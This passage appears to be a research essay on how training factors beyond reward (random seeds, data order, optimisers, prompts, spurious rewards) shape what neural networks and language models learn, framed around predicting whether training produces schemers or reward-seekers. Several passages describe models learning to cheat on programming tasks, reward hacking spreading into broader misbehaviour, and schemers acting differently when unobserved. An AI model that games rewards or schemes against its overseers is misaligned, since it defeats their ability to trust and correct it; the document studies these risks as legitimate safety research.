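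Past training can affect a network only through something that still exists. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) lists the places where its influence can be stored, including the weights, the order of the data, and the running averages of past gradients that many optimisers keep. These averages fade quickly. With the usual settings of the optimiser Adam, a gradient's contribution halves about every 7 steps in one average and every 693 in the other. An influence that lasts for a whole training run is therefore more likely to be stored in the weights.

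### Seeds that agree and nudges that still work

One commenter on the forum post thought that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because people can replicate each other's results. Another replied that agreement between random seeds proves less than it seems to. Even if all but one in 10¹⁵ seeds lead to the same kind of model, picking out the exception takes about 50 bits of information (2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵), which a simple change to the training procedure can easily supply.

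The commenter gave the example of a network 500 neurons wide that learned to separate two groups of points. Training it with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights for about 100 steps and then removing the penalty produced a different boundary from never using the penalty. The difference persisted for at least 5,000 more steps. The first commenter accepted that such nudges probably work but wouldn't call this path dependence, because the path makes no difference in the runs that the process normally produces.

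How much models trained from different seeds differ helps predict what a fixed recipe will produce. The effect of a nudge matters more for comparing two companies with slightly different recipes, or for steering a model early in training. Sensitivity to nudges doesn't rule out a closed form, because the network after 100 steps is a new starting point, and some formulas take the starting point into account.

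### Models that score alike and generalise differently

In the best-known experiment on random seeds, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier.

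On ordinary test sentences, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues also used sentences that a model can't judge by looking for shared words. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentence pairs like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

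The copies performed reasonably consistently on five of the test's six main categories. The large differences appeared where the training data supported two rules almost equally, one based on grammar and one that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence implies the other. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions are equally attractive to a learner with weak inductive biases, and that stronger biases may be needed to make runs agree. On this account, the extra criteria were too weak to settle which rule a copy favored, so it was left to chance.

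The copies also seem to fall into groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found the copies that used grammar and those that relied on shared words in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. This fits the idea that a run settles into one of a few distinct solutions.

A range of 66 points between seeds is far too wide to come from the choice of test questions, but some smaller differences do come from it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points would remain with unlimited test questions. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so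 nearly all of its variation reflected real differences between the trained models.

Like the two four-weight networks, Yang and Park's 278 models responded differently to the same further training. They had similar losses but learned a new task about city geometry with very different success. Such differences can be stored in a model's internal representations. Yang and Park used a model that had generalised well to teach one that hadn't. Training the weaker model to imitate the better one's predictions raised their agreement on the most likely next token from 81% to about 84%, but after fine-tuning, the weaker model's accuracy on the new task was still only 0.07. Training it to imitate the better model's internal representation of the cities, both before and during fine-tuning, raised the accuracy to 0.28.

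Someone hoping for a closed form would want to detect this difference by inspecting the models before fine-tuning. Yang and Park partly succeeded by ranking the models with a simple linear test of their internal states. The top tenth contained 7 of the 15 models that later did well, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Summaries of the geometry of the representations barely helped.

### The order of the data

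The order of two training steps generally affects the result, because the first step changes the weights at which the second computes its gradient. Suppose a model has one weight, w = 0.5. Example A pulls it towards 0 and example B towards 1, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance. Training on A and then B moves w to 0.45 and then 0.505, while training on B and then A moves it to 0.55 and then 0.495.

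More generally, if θ stands for the weights, a step on A with learning rate η changes the gradient for B to approximately

∇L_B(θ) − η × H_B × ∇L_A(θ)

where L_A and L_B are the losses on the two examples and H_B describes how the gradient for B changes as the weights move. The second term is the effect of order. If the data are reshuffled on every pass, these effects point in varying directions and largely cancel, so after 10,000 steps they add up to about 100 times the size of one. If they all pointed the same way, they would add up to 10,000 times.

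LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, tested how much this can matter. A small network learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. It trained on 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of those possible. The starting weights and the training pairs were the same in every condition, and only the order of the pairs differed:

| Order of the training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
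|---|---|
| Reshuffled on every pass | 0.30% after 5,000 passes |
| Sorted in a regular pattern | 99.5% after 487 passes |
| One random order, repeated on every pass | 99.5% after 659 passes |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% after 5,000 passes |

When the training pairs were reshuffled, the network memorised them but didn't learn to add. It failed to learn even the training pairs when they were sorted by answer.

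The order also affected how the successful networks worked. Networks can solve this task by representing numbers as waves of various frequencies. LeDoux's regular pattern had steps of 99, and the strongest frequency early in training was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. This happened with all six seeds tested, though each had different starting weights and training pairs. Under the repeated random order, the first dominant frequency was 2,205. Different seeds can therefore produce very similar networks while a deliberate change of order produces a different one, much as the second commenter argued. The result was predictable only to someone who knew the order.

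The comparison is limited because LeDoux ran the reshuffled condition with only one seed, and that network might have learned to add eventually. One of the six seeds with the regular pattern stalled at 20–25% accuracy. When the divisor was 97 and the network saw about a quarter of all pairs, it also learned to add with reshuffling, and was only about 20% faster with a fixed order. Order seems to matter most when the training data leave a lot undecided about what the network learns.

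Developers of language models often choose the order of training data, for example by moving from general text to mathematics and code. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) studied whether early data make later data harder to learn. They trained some image classifiers on correctly labelled pictures and others on randomly labelled ones, then trained all of them for much longer on mostly correct labels. Narrow networks that had started with random labels remained worse at predicting the correct labels, but in wide networks the gap almost disappeared.

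Networks of every size ended with low accuracy on the random labels, so the narrow networks hadn't simply kept their early answers. But the neurons most active on the early data overlapped more with those later used for the real task in narrow networks than in wide ones. Harwani and Zheng think wide networks can learn the new task with spare neurons, while narrow ones have to repurpose neurons shaped by early training. A circuit can thus lose its original function and still affect what the network learns.

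The effect persisted as language models grew from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English, ended with a higher loss on English than models that had started with English. Harwani and Zheng increased the amount of data along with model size, so the larger models had no more spare capacity relative to their data. However, the models that started with English also saw about twice as much of it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. Harwani and Zheng report that the second half was largely long enough for the models to converge, which makes the extra English less important, but it could still explain some of the difference.

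Yang and Park found a similar effect of early data. They trained some models on text that never related cities in the Americas to cities elsewhere, and added the missing relations only later. On the new task, 62 of the 278 ordinary models had passed a threshold, but none of the 25 fine-tuning runs did.

### Random networks that fit the data

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested whether the path matters by finding networks without gradient descent. They drew random weights repeatedly until a network classified every training example correctly. With small training sets, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent. If that held generally, the architecture and the data would explain generalisation, and the path training took would matter little.

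Some solutions fit the training data perfectly but generalise badly, though ordinary training tends not to find them. Chiang and colleagues produced one by adding a "poisoned" term to the loss, so that a network fitted 11 training examples while failing on five test examples.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the close match to a poor choice of starting weights. They used 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, gradient descent averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and random sampling averaged 82.8%. Those weights were so large that a network's outputs were extreme as soon as it fitted the data, so the loss was tiny, the gradients almost vanished, and training effectively stopped. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while random sampling stayed about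 the same.

Peleg and Hein also separated the effects of width and depth. Increasing width improved the trained networks but hardly changed the random ones, so they attribute the improvement to gradient descent. Increasing depth hurt both, which suggests that the architecture causes the harm.

Sampling by guesswork is feasible only with very few examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got further by using networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. They ran a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and tends to avoid accuracy levels it has already visited often. This lets it reach the rare networks that fit all the data and estimate what accuracy on new images is typical among them. These are the results for their basic network on handwritten digits:

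| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Trained by gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap generally shrank as the training set grew, but for a deeper network it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6. Pakman and colleagues think the effect of training set size explains why earlier experiments disagreed, since those favouring gradient descent used little data and those favouring random sampling used more.

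A large gap would show that gradient descent adds its own bias toward certain models. That bias could still have a closed form, as it does in linear regression, so even a large gap wouldn't establish the kind of path dependence that rules one out.

When random sampling works, good solutions must be common, and *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this to the way an architecture turns weights into functions. Most random settings of the weights in an ordinary network compute simple functions, so a random network that fits the data is probably simple too. Chiang and colleagues' result held when the loss function was changed, but not when the architecture was replaced with one designed without this bias.

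This suggests that the closed form might be how often random weights compute a given function. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). Suppose random weights compute function A with probability 0.6%, B with 0.3% and C with 0.1%, and only these three fit the training data. Discarding all other functions and rescaling gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The calculation has the same form as dropping the wrong answers from a pretrained model's policy. The training data determine which functions remain, and the architecture determines their relative odds.

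For each setting, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks and counted how often each function appeared, treating two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set. The frequencies correlated strongly with the predicted probabilities across several architectures, datasets and optimisers. The predicted probabilities of functions that fit the data varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training almost always produced a function from the small group with the highest predicted probabilities.

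This is good evidence for a rough closed form in the cases they tested. But the predictions rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the tasks had just two possible labels. A rule can also correlate well over such a huge range and still be wrong by a factor of ten about two likely functions. That error could matter a great deal if one of them were a schemer. Mingard and colleagues also report smaller differences that depend on the optimiser and its settings.

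Even if the formula gave the probability of each function perfectly, the function a run ended at would still depend on the seed. If three functions had probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, two independent runs would end at the same one only 46% of the time.

### How training forgets its starting weights

Whether the starting weights still matter after training depends heavily on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from starting weights of 25 different sizes. With plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every size led to more than 99.5% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data left this spread essentially unchanged.

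With Adam, the spread was 4.3 percentage points. With plain gradient descent, a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights reduced the spread to 0.3 points. A well-tuned standard recipe reduced it to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy.

The four-weight network shows how a penalty can do this. Its two versions learned differently because of the constant difference u² − v² in each pair of weights. Now add a penalty of ½λ(u² + v²) to the loss. The data still change u² and v² by equal amounts, but the penalty also shrinks each of them at a rate of 2λ. Their difference is therefore multiplied by

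exp(−2λT)

where T is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far. With λ = 0.01, a difference of 15.94 falls to about 2.2 by the time T reaches 100, and to 0.04 when T is 300. From then on, two such networks that compute the same function will also respond almost identically to new training. A criterion that looks only at what a network computes then has a much better chance of working.

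Das and colleagues propose similar measures of training time for different sources of forgetting. For the noise from small batches, the measure is the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size. This helps explain why many more passes at a low learning rate made so little difference, since going from 300 to 5,000 passes multiplies the measure by about 17, while raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies it by 100. The tenfold increase cut the spread from 22.8 to 9.7 points with batches of 16, but a spread of 23.8 points remained with batches of 128.

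These results complicate an argument in Stein and Raidl's *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026). They argue that sensitivity to starting weights is one of the fundamental properties that make learning hard to understand, and that removing it would fundamentally change how networks learn. In Das and colleagues' experiments, ordinary good practice removed one form of this sensitivity and also improved accuracy. But they varied only the overall size of the starting weights and compared average accuracy, and two networks with the same accuracy can still make different mistakes, as the copies of BERT did.

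### What seeds change in language models

In pretraining, the loss hardly depends on the seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model when both the starting weights and the data order vary. Varying only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the order gave 0.0072. If the two effects were independent and additive, varying both should give about 0.0105. The estimates are rough, with five models per condition, but they suggest that either source alone can produce most of the variation.

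Models whose losses are this similar can still behave quite differently. Suppose that, on one token in every thousand, one model gives the correct token a probability of 50% and another gives it 5%. Their average losses differ by only 0.001 × ln 10, or about 0.0023, well within the normal variation between seeds. If those tokens were the ones that show how a model acts when its input suggests that nobody is checking, the difference would be almost undetectable from the loss.

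In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured such differences using the KL divergence between the predictions of models with different seeds and between 14 million and 410 million parameters. The models became more alike at first, as they learned how common each word is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, as they began to use context, they grew apart, although every model was still getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of common words agreed much better than predictions of rare ones.

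Other features of training are more consistent. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers 50 pretraining runs in the same range of sizes, reports very similar training dynamics across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the kinds of text contributing most at each stage are also largely the same. One run with 410 million parameters was an exception, apparently because its training went wrong.

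*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether models with 3 billion parameters benefit from first training on artificial strings of brackets, and compares three seeds. Without the brackets, the average score on standard tests was between 54.0 and 54.5, depending on the seed. The brackets raised it by 1.7 to 1.9 points. On a grammar test, however, their effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a researcher who ran only one seed might have concluded either that the brackets harm grammar or that they help, depending on the seed.

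The contrast is similar outside the training distribution. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that varying the starting weights or the data order did not change accuracy on familiar data, but the two affected behaviour on unfamiliar data about equally. Yang and Park fine-tuned ten versions of the language model Pythia-410M on facts about invented people. The versions differed only in their pretraining seed, but they scored between 30% and 54% on questions that required combining two facts in a way the training data never had.

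So path dependence can be weak for the loss and strong for behaviour on new inputs in the same models. Arguments about schemers concern behaviour on new inputs, where the evidence is thinner. The largest of these models has 3 billion parameters, and none of the experiments measured anything like a motive. Fehlauer and colleagues' results give some reason to expect less variation in larger models, at least on common text.

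### When the model produces its own data

In supervised learning, a different seed may change the order of the examples, but every run can still see the same ones. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which answers the model tries, and those answers become its training data. Suppose a model uses some unusual strategy in one answer out of a thousand, and training draws 800 answers before the model has changed much. The chance that the strategy never appears is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%. In the other 55% or so of runs, the strategy appears at least once, so it has a chance to earn reward and become more common. Turner's raspberry agent would cause this kind of difference on purpose.

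This kind of luck can stop affecting the result when one strategy clearly earns more reward than the rest and training continues long enough to find it. That is much less likely when strategies earn the same reward, as do the three equally likely right answers in Lochab and colleagues' simulation. Before training, we could have used a criterion that compares the finished policies to predict only that each answer had a one-in-three chance of coming to dominate.

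## Experiments that change reward and other factors one at a time

If reward and the other criteria are separate causes, a researcher should be able to change one, keep the other fixed and see how the trained model differs. The two soon become hard to separate during training, but researchers can still control the starting conditions of a run. Several groups have changed only the reward, only the prompt or only the update rule.

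### Changing only the reward

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, using GRPO. It kept the starting model and training settings the same and varied the rule for giving an answer a reward of 1 instead of 0. One rule rewarded correct answers, and another assigned the reward by coin toss. A third used only questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that wrong answer. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

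| What earned a reward | Gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percentage points | Result for OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | Clear gain |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 | No clear gain |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | No clear gain |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | No clear gain |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 | No clear gain |

For the Qwen model, rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, clearly improved only when correct answers earned the reward. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved only with the more informative rewards. Models from the same family mostly responded alike, which Shao and colleagues attribute to similar pretraining data.

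One relevant difference between the models was that Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 65% of the questions by writing Python code and guessing its output, since it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% when it used only words. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the model's accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised its score to about 59.5%, accounting for a little under half of the gain from random rewards.

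To test whether the habit of reasoning in Python mattered, Shao and colleagues made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," without training them further. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, and even the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score fell, from 41.6% to 22.2%.

They also changed some of the rewards so that any answer containing the word "python" earned nothing. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this removed the gain from rewarding boxed answers. OLMo2-7B-SFT used Python in 98% of its answers and was less accurate with it than without. Rewarding boxed answers or wrong answers made this model worse, but after the change the same two rewards improved it by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively. The change therefore helped one model and hurt the other, depending on what each was already doing.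 Python isn't the whole explanation, though, because rewarding wrong answers still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B just as much on MATH-500 when answers containing "python" earned nothing.

### How random rewards can favour some answers

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so when a coin toss decides the reward, training is as likely to lower an answer's probability as to raise it. If most of the rewarded answers happen to be right, so are most of the penalised ones, and rewarding mostly right answers therefore doesn't explain why coin tosses help.

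Shao and colleagues instead point to a feature of GRPO called clipping. The algorithm often makes several updates using one batch of answers, and clipping keeps the model from changing too much during those updates. With a typical limit of 20%, a reward stops raising a token's probability once it is more than 20% above its value when the answers were drawn, and a penalty stops lowering it once it is more than 20% below that value.

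Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. In the first, a token starts at a probability of 50%. If it rises above the upper limit of 60%, only penalties have an effect, so random rewards push it back down on average. If it falls below the lower limit of 40%, only rewards have an effect, so they push it back up. In the second, a token starts at 85% and cannot exceed its upper limit, which would be 102%. It can only fall below the lower limit, where random rewards push it up on average, so things the model already does very often tend to become more common.

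On this account, the rewards carry no information and the update rule favours habits that the starting model already has. This comes close to isolating what Carlsmith calls an extra criterion. However, the update rule only has this effect if the rewards vary, because the weights change only when rewards differ. Giving a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.1%, 30%, 50% or 70% eventually led to similar gains, but when every answer got 0, the model didn't change.

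When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards brought no reliable improvement over 650 steps, although performance in individual runs rose or fell by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues also kept rewards random while changing the algorithm. Performance stayed flat under two simpler methods, RLOO and REBEL, but could rise or fall considerably under PPO and GRPO. In a simple choice problem unrelated to language, they then found that GRPO drifted towards options that were more likely at the start, while the basic policy gradient method, REINFORCE, did not.

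The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism open. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the explanation, which Chen, Li and colleagues had already disputed in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound on the bias that clipping introduces and argue that the bias is too small to be a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes a model more confident, but this alone does not make it more accurate. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model. They suggest that stronger models are more likely to improve because random rewards do them less damage, since they give fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

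### Memorised questions and low starting scores

Critics have also questioned whether the gains on MATH-500 are real improvements in mathematics. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, it never reproduced the missing text and gave the right answer only 2% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model had seen many of the MATH-500 problems in pretraining.

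Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, while rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model to retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis and studies how such training might switch a model from reasoning to recall. Shao and colleagues' results partly fit the memorisation explanation. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a competition whose questions were written after the models' training data was collected, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

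But the arithmetic test differs from MATH-500 in other ways. Its answers often have many decimal places, so the model would almost never earn a reward for an exact match. Wu and colleagues therefore gave partial credit for close answers. A useful but underused habit, such as writing code, may also raise the score less when the task is a long calculation.

Another criticism is that *Spurious Rewards* reported too low a score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found this problem in it and other papers by comparing their starting scores with those in official releases and standardised evaluations. A summary of *Spurious Rewards* by the chip company Graphcore says the starting score should have been about 64.3%. If the scores after training are right, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to about 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards from 29.1 to about 14.2. Random rewards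 would then produce a little under half as much improvement as correct ones, instead of almost three-quarters.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from getting the model to use a suitable answer format.

Memorised test questions can't explain every result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, using versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its training. The earliest versions barely improved even with rewards for correct answers. Later versions improved with those rewards but not much with random ones. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy when they started from versions saved after the model had begun a further stage of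 training on more carefully chosen data.

A model's starting score did not show how it would respond to training. Two versions that both scored 3.5% before training reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, although both were rewarded for correct answers in the same way. Best runs call for some caution because selecting them requires checking the answers, and a typical run with random rewards gained much less than the best one.

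*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes the cause of the gains as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. But whether the cause is a habit of writing code, memorised answers or general strength in mathematics, it lies in the starting model. The effect of a reward therefore depends on which model is trained with it, and this matters more for separating reward from the other selection criteria than the exact size of the gain.

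### Changing only the prompt

A model's probability of giving an answer depends on the prompt, and so does the gradient of that probability. The same reward for the same answer can therefore change the weights in different directions under different prompts.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* describes training one version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts whose questions were strings of random tokens. In one condition, the nonsense followed an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. In the other, the whole prompt was nonsense. The model started at 20.5% on real test problems in both conditions. With the instruction, the best of 32 runs finished at 68.5%. Without it, no run scored above 23% or below 14.5% at any point. The instruction presumably led the model to produce something like mathematical reasoning, which the random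 updates could then strengthen.

Prompts can also affect how bad behaviour spreads. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the researchers changed the training prompt to say that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated but misbehaved much less in other situations. A plausible explanation is that cheating against someone's wishes is typical of a badly behaved model, while cheating with permission is not, so the same reward strengthens different tendencies in the two cases.

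*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted a model to cheat, discarded every answer in which it cheated, and trained it to give the remaining honest answers without the prompt. Afterwards the model cheated more often than before. The labels can't be the cause, because a perfect reward would have approved every answer used in training. It seems more likely that the honest answers still carried traces of the original prompt, such as reasoning that paid close attention to the tests.

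These two results are a problem for predicting a model's motives from what training rewards. In the Anthropic study, training rewarded the same cheating under both prompts, but the resulting models behaved differently in other situations. In the experiment with perfect labels, the model moved towards behaviour that a correct reward would have penalised. Both results fit the split between reward and other criteria in a broad sense, since something other than reward made the difference. But the prompt changes what a particular reward teaches, rather than being a general preference of training, like a preference for simplicity.

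### Changing only the optimiser or the starting weights

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice between models matters when their errors are equally large. They trained networks to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. They combined four network architectures with three optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights. The optimisers were plain SGD, Adam and a newer method called Muon. Of the 66 pairs of combinations, 59 showed no statistically detectable difference in average error.

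Cortesi and colleagues then trained networks from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, forecasts from networks trained with two different optimisers differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as forecasts from repeated runs with either optimiser alone. These differences were 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the size of the error differed by less than 0.7%.

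In a task as noisy as this one, even quite large disagreements between models hardly affect the score. If the typical error is 1 and we shift a model's forecasts by about 0.1 in ways unrelated to its errors, the typical error becomes the square root of 1 + 0.1², or about 1.005. The disagreements still affected decisions when the researchers used the forecasts to choose portfolios. The amount of trading varied by up to 58% between portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns.

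The size of the optimiser's effect also depended on the architecture. In runs with different seeds, forecasts from Adam and Muon were 2.08 times as far apart as forecasts from repeated runs when the network was simple, but only 1.13 times when it was a transformer, the type of network used in language models. But Cortesi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the penalty on large weights separately for each optimiser, so they compared whole training recipes rather than update rules alone.

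Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that developers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of model they produce, not just for their speed. As an illustration, they trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits, one after another. Networks trained with an optimiser called Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, a variant of Adam. Their internal representations also took up fewer dimensions, even when the networks started from the same weights. Shampoo takes into account how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, and Pascanu and colleagues think this avoids wasteful changes that interfere with what the network has already learned. They present these examples as closer to thought experiments than to tests of a finished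 method. But the idea could be useful for large pretrained models, whose architecture is usually fixed before anyone wants to change their behaviour.

Comparisons like these can mislead if one optimiser is faster, because after the same number of steps two networks might differ only in how much they have learned. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared networks when they reached the same training loss. They varied the learning rate and an exponent p that controls how strongly the optimiser rescales each weight's step according to its past gradients. A p of 0 means no rescaling, and 0.5 gives a method close to Adam.

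At equal loss, the learning rate's effect on how updates were spread across the network largely disappeared, but the effect of p remained. In an image task, a larger p reduced the loss on most examples but could increase it on the hardest ones. These results don't contradict Das and colleagues' finding that a higher learning rate helps a network forget its starting weights, because the learning rate could affect accuracy on new images without changing how updates are spread at a given loss.

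Architecture is harder to isolate because every network also needs starting weights, and the usual way of choosing those weights may cause part of an apparent difference between architectures. Researchers can check this with meta-learning, which searches for starting weights that make a network good at learning a certain family of tasks. In experiments with 430 models of four common types, meta-learning greatly reduced the performance differences between architectures and sometimes removed them. Architecture still mattered somewhat, since the types that did well with ordinary starting weights also tended to benefit more from the search. All four types generalised poorly to problems far from those used in the search.

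### Why the effects can't be divided into shares

Each of these experiments changes something and observes a difference, so reward and the other factors do pass the test of being separately adjustable. It is tempting to go further and ask how much of the result is due to each. The experiment with stored answers and random rewards in *Probe with Participation Trophies* shows why this can fail. One of its two versions of OLMo-2 came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, and each learned both from its own answers and from the other's. These are the average gains in percentage points over 16 runs:

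| | Earlier version learns | Later version learns |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Answers from the later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Changing both the learner and the answers (top left to bottom right in the table) adds 13.1 points. Changing only the learner adds 3.9 points, and changing only the answers adds 2.3. These separate gains sum to 6.2 points, so the other 6.9 appear only when both change.

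There is no neutral way to divide up those 6.9 points, so the learner has no single share of the total gain. If we change the learner first and the answers second, the learner contributes 3.9 points, or about 30% of the total. If we change the answers first, it contributes 10.8 points, or about 82%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of changing the learner with the original answers, and the second measures it with the new ones.

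A repeat of the experiment might give quite different numbers, because a few runs have a large influence on the averages. With answers from the earlier version, one run of the later version rose from 13.5% to 80%, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points. But each factor's share depends on the order of the changes whenever the effect of one factor varies with the other, as it also did when Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python.

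Switching to a logarithmic scale solves the problem in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, but it doesn't clearly solve it here, because changing the learner multiplies the average gain by 7.5 with the earlier version's answers and by 4.7 with the later version's. The averages are noisy enough that this difference could be due to chance.

A developer can still learn a lot by changing one factor in a particular setup, but the result may not hold in another setup. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning to exploit a faulty reward even after researchers had primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A developer who had tested the reward only on the Llama model might have concluded that it was safe to use.

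## Comparing kinds of model that earn equal reward

Defenders of the split mainly want to use it to predict what motives a trained model will have, which these experiments didn't test. If a reward-seeker and a schemer would earn the same reward, the prediction must be based on the other criteria.

Carlsmith's example of a house-buyer, who wants a low price but has other preferences too, shows how much it matters that the models earn equal reward. Suppose the other preferences typically make one house worth £5,000 more or less to the buyer than another, with differences that follow a bell curve. If one of two houses is £10,000 cheaper, the buyer will choose it about 98% of the time. If it is £500 cheaper, the buyer will choose it about 54% of the time, and if the prices are equal, we can't predict the choice better than chance until we learn more about the buyer. But if the unknown preferences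 were ten times as strong, the buyer would choose a house that was £10,000 cheaper only 58% of the time.

We can predict a buyer's choice from price when the differences in price are large compared with whatever else the buyer cares about. For AI training, nobody has measured how much reward differs between a good schemer and a good reward-seeker, or how strongly training's other selection criteria favor one over the other.

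### The behavioral selection model

The most developed attempt to reason about such ties is *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the model that affects its behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris claim that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to select it, and that "implicit priors" also affect which patterns end up in control. One rough way to measure a pattern's influence is to remove it from the network and calculate the KL divergence between the model's action probabilities with and without it.

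A motive is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. To estimate how strongly training selects for a motive, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes and effects. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the code. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which together determine the reward. Reward strengthens the patterns that produced the actions, and patterns that are strong at the end of training influence what the agent does in deployment, when people use it for real work. That influence has later effects, such as money or power.

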